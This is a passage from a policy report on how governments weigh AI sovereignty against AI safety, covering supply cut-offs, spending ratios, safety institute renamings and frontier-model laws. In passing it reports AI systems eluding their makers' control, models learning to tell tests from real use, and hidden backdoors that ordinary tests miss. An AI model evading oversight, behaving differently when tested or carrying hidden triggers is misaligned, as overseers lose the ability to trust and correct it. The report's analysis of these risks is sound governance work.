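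There is now strong evidence that cut-offs happen, but less clarity about how much damage they do, since the one in June was brief and left older models available. The June cut-off may also have harmed safety work, because the order reportedly reached the UK's AISI while it was evaluating the models, according to Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*.

### Foreign access to data and foreign influence on answers

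AI makes the CLOUD Act, the American law on data held abroad, a bigger concern because officials who use a chatbot to summarise or draft documents may send it whole files. Data localisation does not solve the problem, since the law applies to the company wherever its servers are. Procurement rules on supplier ownership come closer to solving it, and the European Commission has proposed such rules for its most sensitive public contracts.

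The American government certainly has the legal power to access European public data, but how often it uses that power is much less certain. In June 2026 the Commission told the European Parliament that dependence on big cloud and AI providers would "continue to expose data to third-country access" (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). That statement describes a vulnerability but doesn't include the number of requests made.

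A foreign supplier's model can also influence users without their noticing, because a person who asks a chatbot a question can't easily tell what a model from another country would have answered. China requires companies to register generative AI systems and filter their output. Taiwan built its own model, TAIDE, partly as a counterweight to Chinese models that follow "core socialist" values, according to Tanner and colleagues. Singapore wanted its SEA-LION models to avoid a "West Coast American bias".

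Governments have good evidence that such slants exist, because they can read China's rules and put the same questions to different models. It is harder to show that a slanted answer changes what people believe or how they vote. Some officials also fear backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. These are especially hard to rule out, because ordinary tests would not reveal a well-made one. Looking for backdoors takes the same skills as testing for other dangers, so a government worried about foreign influence has its own reason to pay for a testing institute.

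Protecting against a cut-off can increase the risk of foreign influence. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download a copy that can't be taken back. But many of the most popular open-weight models are Chinese. Tanner and colleagues report 818 million downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, compared with 601 million for American models and 141 million for EU models.

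### Missing languages and lost income

Models learn mostly from text, so they tend to do worse in languages with little writing online. National and regional models are the usual remedy. Singapore's government put about $52 million into SEA-LION, and developers in the United Arab Emirates built Jais for Arabic. The evidence for this gap is better than the evidence for hidden influence, because researchers can give models the same tasks in different languages and compare the scores.

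Building such models can also be unfair to the people they are meant to serve. Yew and colleagues report that Scale AI paid workers $21.55 an hour for German and $1.43 for Telugu, a language of southern India. They worry that the promise to leave no language behind makes this kind of work look like a service to the community.

Countries fear losing income because a few foreign companies dominate the market. The EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, according to the Commission's June report. The United States controls 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. When a European company rents American cloud services, much of what it pays leaves Europe, and European providers have less to spend on catching up. Governments respond with subsidies and with procurement rules that favour local firms.

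These figures show that the market is concentrated, but not that Europe would be richer if it bought from European suppliers. A hospital that buys a better or cheaper service from abroad may gain more than a local supplier loses. Tanner and colleagues suggest distinguishing industrial policy from protectionism by asking whether a policy builds capacity at home while leaving the market open, or mainly keeps foreign suppliers out. They also warn that governments may end up with expensive systems that few people use.

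Much of the money governments spend on AI sovereignty also goes abroad. Nvidia was on track to earn $20 billion in one fiscal year from countries building their own AI infrastructure, according to The Republic of Agora (2025).

### Spending on sovereignty and on testing

The table compares funding for sovereign computing power or national models with funding for the public body that tests AI. The Indian figures come from the plan for the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, and the Canadian figures come from the April 2024 federal budget. The British testing figure is AISI's stated annual funding. The EU testing figure comes from a 2025 tender for outside experts to help the Commission's AI Office evaluate models.

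| | Sovereign computing or models | Testing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | About €1 billion in firm EU money for gigafactories, from the budget that ends in 2027 | About €9 million, from the same long-term budget | 110 to 1 |
| UK | Up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, or £125 million a year if spread over four years | £66 million a year for AISI | 2 to 1 |
| India | ₹45.6 billion for computing, over five years | ₹205 million for "Safe and Trusted AI", over the same five years | 220 to 1 |
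| Canada | C$2 billion for computing, over five years | C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, over the same five years | 40 to 1 |

The Indian and Canadian ratios are the most reliable because each compares two parts of one plan over the same years. The EU ratio exaggerates the gap because the tender leaves out the AI Office's own staff, while the UK ratio understates it because the UK also pays for a public computing service for researchers. Even so, the UK spends far more on testing, relative to sovereignty, than India, Canada or the EU.

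A high ratio doesn't prove that a government neglects safety. Chips cost far more than testers, so even a government that cared equally about computing and safety would spend more on computing. Researchers can also use public computers for safety work, and the AI Office's budget doesn't reflect its legal powers over developers. "Testing" covers work as different as India's programme, which pays for research on subjects such as bias and deepfakes, and AISI's examination of the most capable models for dangerous abilities. All these sums are commitments, which governments may not spend in full.

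The ratios also don't show that sovereignty took money from safety. India and Canada committed both sums in the spring of 2024, before the Seoul summit, when international meetings were still mainly about safety. The change of tone at later summits can't explain this spending. Canada already called its computing plan a "sovereign" strategy. At most, the spending shows that governments were already using the sovereignty frame in domestic policy while they signed international declarations about safety.

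Of the four steps in governing a risk, naming has gone well for the five sovereignty risks, but progress on the other three has been uneven. The EU has plenty of data on its dependence, but the strongest European rules on cloud ownership are still proposals, and most of the gigafactory money is still only hoped for. This is weaker than the "strong uptake" predicted in the two-by-two table, although the Commission only proposed its package in June.

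### Can a country control the whole AI stack?

Tanner and colleagues think that full control is out of reach for almost any country. Their argument starts from the way an AI service depends on every layer beneath it. A chatbot needs a model, the model needs a data centre, and the data centre needs chips, electricity, water and minerals. Different countries dominate different layers:

- China refines most of the critical minerals.
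- The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips.
- Taiwan manufactures those chips, mostly to American designs, and South Korea supplies much of the memory.
- American companies lead in cloud computing and, with Chinese ones, in frontier models.

A shortage in any one of these layers affects everything above it. A country that wanted full control would have to match the world leader in every layer at once, and those leaders got there through huge scale and decades of research across borders. Even the United States depends on Taiwan for chips and on China for minerals. China comes closest to having the whole stack, but it has had to develop substitutes for chips and equipment that it can't freely buy. Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls self-sufficiency "a logistical impossibility for most countries".

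Tanner and colleagues propose managed interdependence instead. Once a government has mapped its dependence, it asks whether a disruption to each layer would delay everything else, whether policy could improve matters within three to five years, whether other suppliers exist, and how to limit the damage if they don't. It invests where the answers are most promising and requires technical standards that make it easier to switch suppliers. Most countries have the widest choice in applications, such as a medical or legal tool adapted to local law and language.

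They advise the EU to build computing centres where power is cheap and demand is high, and to resist spreading them across all member states. The gigafactory plan only partly follows this advice. It favours a few very large sites, but EuroHPC JU expects to place them in at least seven countries.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, and CEPS also lists large American technology companies among its donors. Both institutes disclose this and say that donations do not influence their findings. The conclusion suits companies that sell to foreign governments, but the argument relies mostly on facts about supply chains that anyone can check.

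A bigger weakness is that managed interdependence works less well when the alternative suppliers are in the same country. A European bank that used both Anthropic and OpenAI would have kept one supplier in June 2026, because the order named only one company. An order covering every American developer could cut off both. Four months before the cut-off, Tanner and colleagues acknowledged that contracts offer limited protection "under geopolitical stress".

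### Should Europe build its own frontier models?

Some European leaders want to do more than manage Europe's dependence. After the Dublin meeting, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe needed €500 billion for AI, including money to develop its own frontier models (trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026)). The money would come from private investors and the next EU budget. France, Germany and the Commission had already launched a frontier AI initiative in November 2025.

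Supporters can argue that a customer with no other supplier has little bargaining power, so managed interdependence needs a credible alternative. Waiting may also make the problem worse. The Commission's June report says European businesses will keep relying on American AI to the detriment of European companies "struggling to work at the frontier". Brookings' *Making the case for a third AI technology stack* (2025) adds that a Europe-led alternative to American and Chinese technology would increase competition and give countries an option consistent with democratic norms.

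The main objection to a European project is cost. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, which a group of independent experts finished in September 2026, treats access to frontier AI as crucial but concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. Von der Leyen's €500 billion is about 500 times what the EU has firmly committed to gigafactories.

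Stanford FSI thinks a third stack could work only if a coalition of middle powers agreed on common standards for buying AI and pooled their purchasing power.

The two sides are closer than they sound, and disagree mainly about how much to spend on frontier models and how soon. A frontier model is one layer of the stack, so Europe could build one without controlling the rest. Tanner and colleagues recommend specialised models for now, but also continued investment in frontier models for later.

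That depends largely on how much worse it is to have the second-best model. Tanner and colleagues cite an estimate that open models lag the best closed ones by about 15 months. An office that drafts letters or sorts applications can tolerate that lag, but a team defending a power grid may not be able to if the attackers have a newer model. So for most public services, a good open model that Europeans can run themselves is probably enough protection. The case for spending hundreds of billions rests on the fewer uses where the best model matters.

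### Sovereignty as a product

Companies and governments also use "sovereignty" as a selling point. According to Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, the word now covers everything from national language models to chip factories and data localisation rules. Sellers can therefore choose the meaning that suits their product.

The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, offers other countries packages of chips, data systems, models and cybersecurity. It also directs American development finance towards AI projects. Michael Kratsios told the Delhi summit that countries could become sovereign by adopting American technology. He has said that the full package was a response to China's success in exporting complete telecoms networks. Tanner and colleagues think that buyers may see the package as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and that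 most countries neither need nor can absorb all of it. They recommend selling the parts separately and adapting them to local needs.

American cloud companies have their own sovereign products. Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in a European Sovereign Cloud, which will keep customers' data and records of how customers have set up their systems in the EU. Microsoft offers something similar. In 2025 a French minister called such partnerships "sovereignty-washing".

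Yew and colleagues point out that sellers promise sovereignty to buyers with opposing interests. Nvidia sells "sovereign AI" to governments that want more control over AI, and "self-sovereign AI" to businesses that want help dealing with government scrutiny.

### What the history of oil suggests

In their paper on the commodification of AI sovereignty, Yew and colleagues compare these offers with how foreign oil companies operated in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Aramco, then an American company, presented its business in Saudi Arabia as a partnership that would modernise the country. It hired historians and political scientists to help promote this story, which also supported the monarchy's claims to territory. Nvidia now talks about partnership and national leadership in much the same way, and governments benefit from repeating this language.

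Local names could hide foreign control. One historian wrote that the only Iraqi thing about the Iraq Petroleum Company was the location of the oil. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, now BP, calculated the government's royalties with complicated formulas, which turned a political dispute over who should control the oil into a technical one over how to divide the money. Yew and colleagues see something similar when cloud companies offer encryption and other "sovereignty controls" but keep the power to suspend the service.

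Oil-producing countries still depended on foreign experts after nationalising their industries, because local workers had mostly learned to operate particular companies' machines. Research and engineering stayed elsewhere. Nvidia says it has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. If they learn mainly Nvidia's tools, the training could similarly make it harder for India to change supplier. Companies that use Nvidia's NeMo software in commercial products need a licence, which starts at $4,500 per chip per year.

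Yew and colleagues therefore want governments to measure how much technology they actually acquire. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, scores its suppliers on local training, research and salaries. A similar score for AI could separate skills that work with any supplier's technology from skills that work with only one supplier's.

The comparison has limits, some of which Yew and colleagues acknowledge. Oil companies came to extract a resource, whereas AI companies come to sell a product. A country that nationalised an oil field still had the oil, but the chips in a seized data centre would soon be out of date. However, a buyer of AI can sometimes copy what it needs, since anyone can download an open-weight model.

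### When does buying "sovereign" AI reduce dependence?

A purchase reduces dependence if it leaves the seller and the seller's government with fewer ways to coerce the buyer. By this standard, most sovereign products reduce some forms of dependence and leave others unchanged.

| Purchase | What the buyer gains | Where the dependence remains |
|---|---|---|
| American company's cloud with data kept in the EU | Control over where data is stored | The parent company must obey American law and can suspend the service |
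| Locally owned data centre that a foreign company runs | Ownership of the buildings and equipment | Daily operation and many security decisions |
| European gigafactory with American chips | Computing power that keeps running if chip exports stop | New chips and spare parts |
| Open-weight model on the buyer's own computers | A copy that nobody can withdraw | Newer versions, and any slant or flaw from training |

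The second row describes Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42, an AI company close to the UAE's government. The UAE keeps ownership of the physical infrastructure through G42, while Microsoft runs it and handles cloud services and legal compliance. The UAE gets advanced computing power sooner than it could have built it alone, which may well justify the agreement, but it gives up many of the decisions that the word "sovereign" implies it would make.

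Whether a product is worth buying also depends on which risk the buyer wants to reduce. Storing data in the country does little to protect it from American legal orders, but it may satisfy a national privacy law. An open-weight model protects against the supplier cutting off access, but not against hidden influence unless someone tests the model.

A government could check a supplier's claims with a week-long drill. It would shut out the supplier's staff, updates and remote connections and see whether its own people could keep the service running. A longer drill would reveal more, since software grows riskier each month it goes without security updates, but a week would be enough to expose a service that needs the supplier's permission to start.

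## Which risks lose attention, and which survive under another name?

When a risk drops out of international texts, governments may have stopped working on it, left it to each country, or continued that work under another name. The summit declarations alone can't show which happened, so it helps to look at what agencies and lawmakers were doing at home.

### Loss of control, accidents and racing

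Loss of control appeared in the Bletchley Declaration but in none of the three later ones. It returned in the G7 chair's statement of October 2026, after a summer of incidents, including the one in AISI's own laboratory. In September, after reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, President Trump had asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This roughly fits Kingdon's idea of policy windows, since officials returned to the subject only after things had gone wrong.

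Accidents in widely used models got less attention from the start. The Bletchley signatories worried about unintended harm as well as misuse, and in Seoul leaders wanted their safety institutes to monitor incidents together. A fault in a popular model can reach users in dozens of countries on the same day, and most of their governments have no authority over the developer. The Delhi declaration leaves such faults to voluntary industry measures, although G7 ministers have since discussed sharing information about incidents.

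A third danger is that companies or countries cut safeguards because they are racing each other. None of the four declarations names this danger, so it had little attention to lose. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how politicians and companies use the race as an argument against rules. In 2025, for example, the US Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and supporters warned that without it America would lose to China. The moratorium did not become law.

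Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three assumptions:

- A country that moves faster gains a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.
- Rules slow innovation down. Abiri thinks that clear rules often help, because uncertainty about liability puts investors off.
- The lead makes the country safer. According to Abiri, deregulation also makes dangerous capabilities easier for adversaries to get.

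The first reply is weaker than it looks, because a gap that is small on benchmarks can be larger in practice. But a country that repeals a safety law to gain a few months may go without that law for years.

### What the International AI Safety Report covers

Scientists continued to describe risks that the declarations left out. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in February 2026, shortly before the Delhi summit. Yoshua Bengio again led the work, with more than 100 experts. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

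- Malicious use covers crime and fake content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks cover effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

The experts thought that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities needed to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. They also found that models were getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes test results harder to trust.

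The report has no legal authority, makes no policy recommendations, and doesn't require governments to respond. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, but the writers had the final say over its content. This independence lets them be blunter than diplomats, but it also means no government has agreed to their conclusions.

Ministers sometimes use the report. In 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, cited its first edition when he explained to Parliament why AI models might themselves be dangerous.

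The second edition is also narrower than the first, which had separate sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. By design, it concentrates on emerging risks from frontier AI and leaves broader concerns to bodies such as the new UN scientific panel. Some risks therefore lost attention even in a document about safety.

### Harms that governments leave to each other

A government that claims control over AI in its territory can also use that claim to reject outside criticism of its police cameras and welfare software. Human rights groups thought the Delhi summit let governments do this. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that Amnesty International objected to automated welfare systems already in use, as well as to predictive policing and biometric surveillance. Amnesty argued that voluntary pledges are no substitute for enforceable rules that give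 victims a remedy. In 2024 it had warned that automated welfare systems in India and elsewhere could wrongly deny people essential benefits because of flawed data, biased algorithms and too little human oversight.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the summit "promises little more than spectacle". A coalition of similar groups said the organisers had not meaningfully taken up grassroots proposals for transparency duties and independent oversight.

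Mahapatra (2026) observed in *India AI Impact Summit* that speakers in Delhi discussed "democratic AI" mainly as access to computing power, data and models, and less as a matter of rights. Wider access would help a start-up that can't afford chips, but it wouldn't help a family removed from a welfare list by a computer, because they need someone who can hear an appeal.

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) reports that the summit was the first in the series open to people without an invitation, but that civil society organisations were excluded from the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, made this point on a panel that the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. People who work on AI ethics and AI safety increasingly meet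 at side events such as AI Safety Connect.

These critics are mostly campaigners, and no summit in the series could pass the laws they wanted. Alanoca and Okolo think societal impact was never really central to the earlier summits either. The neglect of these harms therefore predates the sovereignty frame, although that frame gives governments another reason not to discuss them.

The only treaty on the subject is a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU and 18 countries had signed it by March 2026, but none had ratified it. Even once it is in force, governments will not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.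 The EU's AI Act contains a similar exemption, so both texts leave states to govern some of their own most intrusive surveillance.

Jobs and the environment were easier to mention in Delhi because they fit the development frame. Mahapatra found that prominent speakers talked often about skills and opportunity but less about protecting workers. The declaration has a section on energy efficiency, so Mahapatra's claim that the summit left rising electricity demand unaddressed is slightly too strong. But that section sets no limits or targets, and data centres already used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

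Golpayegani and colleagues found that environmental impact was also underrepresented in 13 documents that the EU, the UN, the OECD and similar bodies published between 2018 and 2025. A legal researcher coded six of the documents by hand, and software grouped the sentences of all 13 by topic. Recent EU texts gave environmental impact much less attention than texts from other bodies did. The EU had moved from ethical principles to compliance and enforcement. That shift makes a text more binding, but the text may then omit risks that inspectors have no procedure for checking.

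### From safety to security in London

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, just after the Paris summit. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name was meant to reflect work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to military scientists. It would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

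It is debatable how much the renaming changed. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new remit a significant departure. In 2023 the government had described a broad task, from social harms such as bias to humanity losing control of AI. But *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported that critics were already complaining in October 2024, four months before the renaming, that the first institutes neglected bias and fairness. The institutes in the UK, the United States and Japan concentrated on testing advanced models for risks such as cyber, chemical and biological misuse, so in dropping bias the British government was partly giving up work that its institute had done little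 of.

Kyle said in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), that his department dealt with bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge. These programmes may be useful, but they do not give bias a place in the institute that tests frontier models. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

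Loss of control became less prominent but did not disappear. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) notes that the institute's founding aims included it. The press release about the new name does not list it. Kyle returns to it near the end of his written statement, where he warns of risks "from the models themselves" and calls the institute critical to dealing with them.

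### Two new names in Washington

In June 2025, the United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Lutnick said it would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This wording puts loss of control at a disadvantage, because nobody can fully demonstrate it before it happens.

Lutnick also gave the centre, which tests American models for danger, tasks that belong to the sovereignty frame. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he asks it to look for backdoors in adversaries' models and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

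Some of the older work continued. The Safety Institute had set up a taskforce with the defence, energy and homeland security departments to test AI models for national security risks. The taskforce was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

By November 2026 the centre had yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research on how safely AI systems performed. Two former government officials said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money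 and influence.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 separately told national security agencies to develop a classified test of how well frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners.

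*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the voluntary framework was ready by August. The White House still had not published it in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). The American government therefore still works on cyber misuse, but outsiders can see less of what it finds. Secrecy is reasonable for a test that might teach attackers something, but it also means that allies who rely on American models can't check the results.

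### The network of institutes

The institutes' international network changed its name too. Institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding statement described its members as technical bodies that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and minimise harm (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

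In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the need for measurement to keep up with the technology. It also said public trust was vital to AI adoption. All ten members stayed, including the United States.

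The technical work has continued under the new name. When the members met in Seoul in 2026, they had just completed their first joint guidance, on how to choose tests, compare results between laboratories and bring out everything a model can do. A tester who gives up too early on the last of these will underestimate a dangerous model. The members planned to work on AI agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

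Governments can agree on "measurement" more easily than on "safety", because measuring a risk doesn't commit anyone to act on the result. The network can help its members agree on how dangerous a model is, but it cannot stop a company from releasing that model.

### Binding rules on frontier models

While the summit declarations grew softer, lawmakers in the EU and three American states introduced binding rules for the largest AI developers.

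California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework for their frontier models and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn about catastrophic dangers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident also has to happen in one of three ways:

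- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

A binding law thus explicitly covers loss of control, though it mostly leaves out ordinary accidents. If a popular model gave thousands of patients the wrong dose of a medicine, the harm could be enormous without fitting any of the three descriptions.

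New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It will be the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

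The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply, names four risks to examine: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers must also document how much energy their models use.

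| | Extra duty or feature | Which of the nine listed risks it binds |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Protection for whistleblowers | Severe misuse; loss of control |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reports within 72 hours | Much the same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 | Much the same as California |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Misuse; loss of control; large accidents; environmental cost, but only through records of energy use |

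The state laws leave companies a lot of freedom. A Californian developer writes its own framework and may weaken it under competitive pressure, as long as it publishes the change and a reason. This only makes it harder to cut safeguards quietly in a race. SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so a developer that found a way to train a dangerous model with less computation could fall outside it.

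These laws also protect people in other countries who had no vote on them, so countries can depend on foreign regulators as well as foreign suppliers. A hospital in Kenya benefits if California makes a developer examine its model for dangerous behaviour. If California repealed the law, the hospital would lose that protection and have no say in the decision.

According to the two-by-two table, governments using the sovereignty frame would do least about loss of control and widespread accidents. The EU is a partial exception. In June 2026 it promoted technological sovereignty, and two months later it gained the power to restrict or withdraw dangerous models, including those built in Europe. But lawmakers had approved that power in 2024, before the sovereignty package, and the AI Office had few staff to use it. The American state laws are a poor test of the prediction because the three states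 did not present them as a way to reduce dependence on foreigners.

### Which risks do official documents cover?

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal laws, bills, executive orders and other texts with major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The texts came from AGORA, a collection kept by Georgetown University's CSET. The study used a list of 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogues dangers that researchers have identified.

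Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the documents. Researchers chose it after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. For each risk, the model scored each document 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention and 3 for a detailed description of measures against the risk.

The most covered risk was attacks on AI systems, which 332 documents mentioned, followed by inadequate governance with 267. No document mentioned the welfare of AI systems, and only nine mentioned the dangers of AI agents interacting with each other. The table gives the category closest to each risk discussed here.

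| Risk | Closest category in the study | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 71 |
| Racing | Competitive dynamics | 251 | 41 |
| Surveillance | Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 130 | 50 |
| Cyber or biological misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Discrimination | Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
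| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental cost | Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
| Job loss | Inequality and worse employment | 36 | 7 |

The low figure for loss of control fits the pattern in the summit texts, but it depends on the choice of category. Another 123 documents mentioned AI with dangerous capabilities, which partly overlaps with loss of control. Washington has not neglected accidents as the summits have. Unreliable systems were among the most covered risks, and American officials have long experience of checking whether products work.

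Hung and colleagues caution that their counts give bills that never became law the same weight as major executive orders, and that AGORA leaves out general laws that also apply to AI, such as most workplace safety rules. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the classifier also tends to mark a risk as covered when a text merely contains language about governance. A text that urges America to win the AI race might count as one about the dangers of racing. The study's appendix also swaps the definitions of "fraud" and "cyberattacks". If the classifier used the swapped definitions, the misuse figure would be 160 instead of 112.

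The study treats six years as a single period, so it can't show whether attention to a risk rose or fell. It also can't compare safety risks with sovereignty risks, because the MIT list has no category for a foreign supplier cutting off access.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a smaller comparison that includes documents from other countries and from companies. It scores 21 texts against 29 risks, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a mention, 2 for measures and 3 for measures with enforcement. The average score was 0.64. Only 2% of the scores were 3s, nearly all of them for EU law. Of the eight groups of risks, alignment and control had the highest average, 1.04, while economic and social risks scored close to 0. The post selects texts for their relevance to frontier AI and includes the safety frameworks of leading companies, which may explain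 why its results seem to contradict the American count. Anthropic's framework scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act.

One person did the scoring, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. The paper's more useful point is that companies write detailed rules about technical dangers and very little about market concentration or lost jobs. The paper called for a way to connect the companies' expertise with public authority. SB 53 partly does this by legally requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

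### Where each risk stands

The table places the nine listed risks, and racing, on the four steps of governing, from naming a risk to making binding rules. "Internationally" covers agreements and joint bodies of several governments, but the EU counts as "at home". The "at home" column describes the governments that have gone furthest, and most countries have done less. The placements are judgements as of December 2026.

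| Risk | Internationally | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber or biological misuse | Named by the G7 chair; shared testing methods; no binding rules for AI developers | All four steps in the EU; binding rules in California for the most severe cases |
| Loss of control | Named by the G7 chair and the International AI Safety Report, but not in Delhi; no binding rules | All four steps in the EU, with few staff; binding rules in California |
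| Accidents in widely used models | Named by scientists; G7 ministers have discussed sharing incident reports | Named and measured; binding in the EU for serious incidents |
| Supply cut-off | Discussed privately at Evian; no binding rules | Named, measured and partly funded in the EU; ownership rules only proposed |
| Foreign access to data | Left mostly to national law | Named; binding privacy rules in the EU and South Korea; stricter EU cloud rules only proposed |
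| Exclusion of languages and peoples | Named; companies have promised better tests | Named, funded and measured in Singapore; few binding rules |
| Surveillance and discrimination by a state | Named by about 40 countries in Geneva; treaty signed but not ratified as of March 2026 | Some practices banned in the EU, with exemptions for national security |
| Job loss | Named; companies have promised data | Named and measured; few binding rules specific to AI |
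| Environmental cost | Named; an observatory collects data | Named and measured; EU developers must document energy use |
| Cutting safeguards in a race | Not named in the summit declarations | Named often in American federal texts; limited only indirectly, through published safety frameworks |

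## What happened when climate change was recast as a matter of security and sovereignty?

Governments have reframed climate change several times, and some of the results are now visible. From 2007, European and island states presented it at the United Nations as a threat to international security. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each state sets its own emission targets. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many governments also began to treat energy as a question of dependence on foreign suppliers.

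### Climate change at the Security Council

Environmental groups started the security argument. From 1988 they warned that warming would create millions of "climate refugees", partly to pressure Western governments reluctant to accept that there was a problem, according to Oels's *From ‘Securitization’ of Climate Change to ‘Climatization’ of the Security Field* (2012). In April 2007 the UK took the subject to the UN Security Council. The Council has only 15 members, five with a veto, but it can impose sanctions and authorise force. The UN's climate negotiations include nearly every country and work by consensus.

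In *Climatizing the UN Security Council*, Maertens (2021) counts five official open debates on climate change between 2007 and 2020. The first two followed disappointing climate conferences, including the failure at Copenhagen in 2009, so supporters were partly looking for another venue. The 2011 debate produced a presidential statement, which carries less weight than a resolution. In 2019 India's delegate warned that thinking in terms of security "brings the wrong actors to the table" and usually leads to military solutions.

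In 2021, Ireland and Niger proposed a UN Security Council resolution that would have made climate-related risks a central part of the UN's conflict prevention and added them to the mandates of peacekeeping missions. To win over sceptics, they had already dropped a request that the secretary-general consider appointing a special representative, according to Security Council Report (2021), an organisation that follows the Council. On 13 December 2021, twelve members voted in favour, Russia and India voted against, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the resolution failed even though 113 countries had sponsored it.

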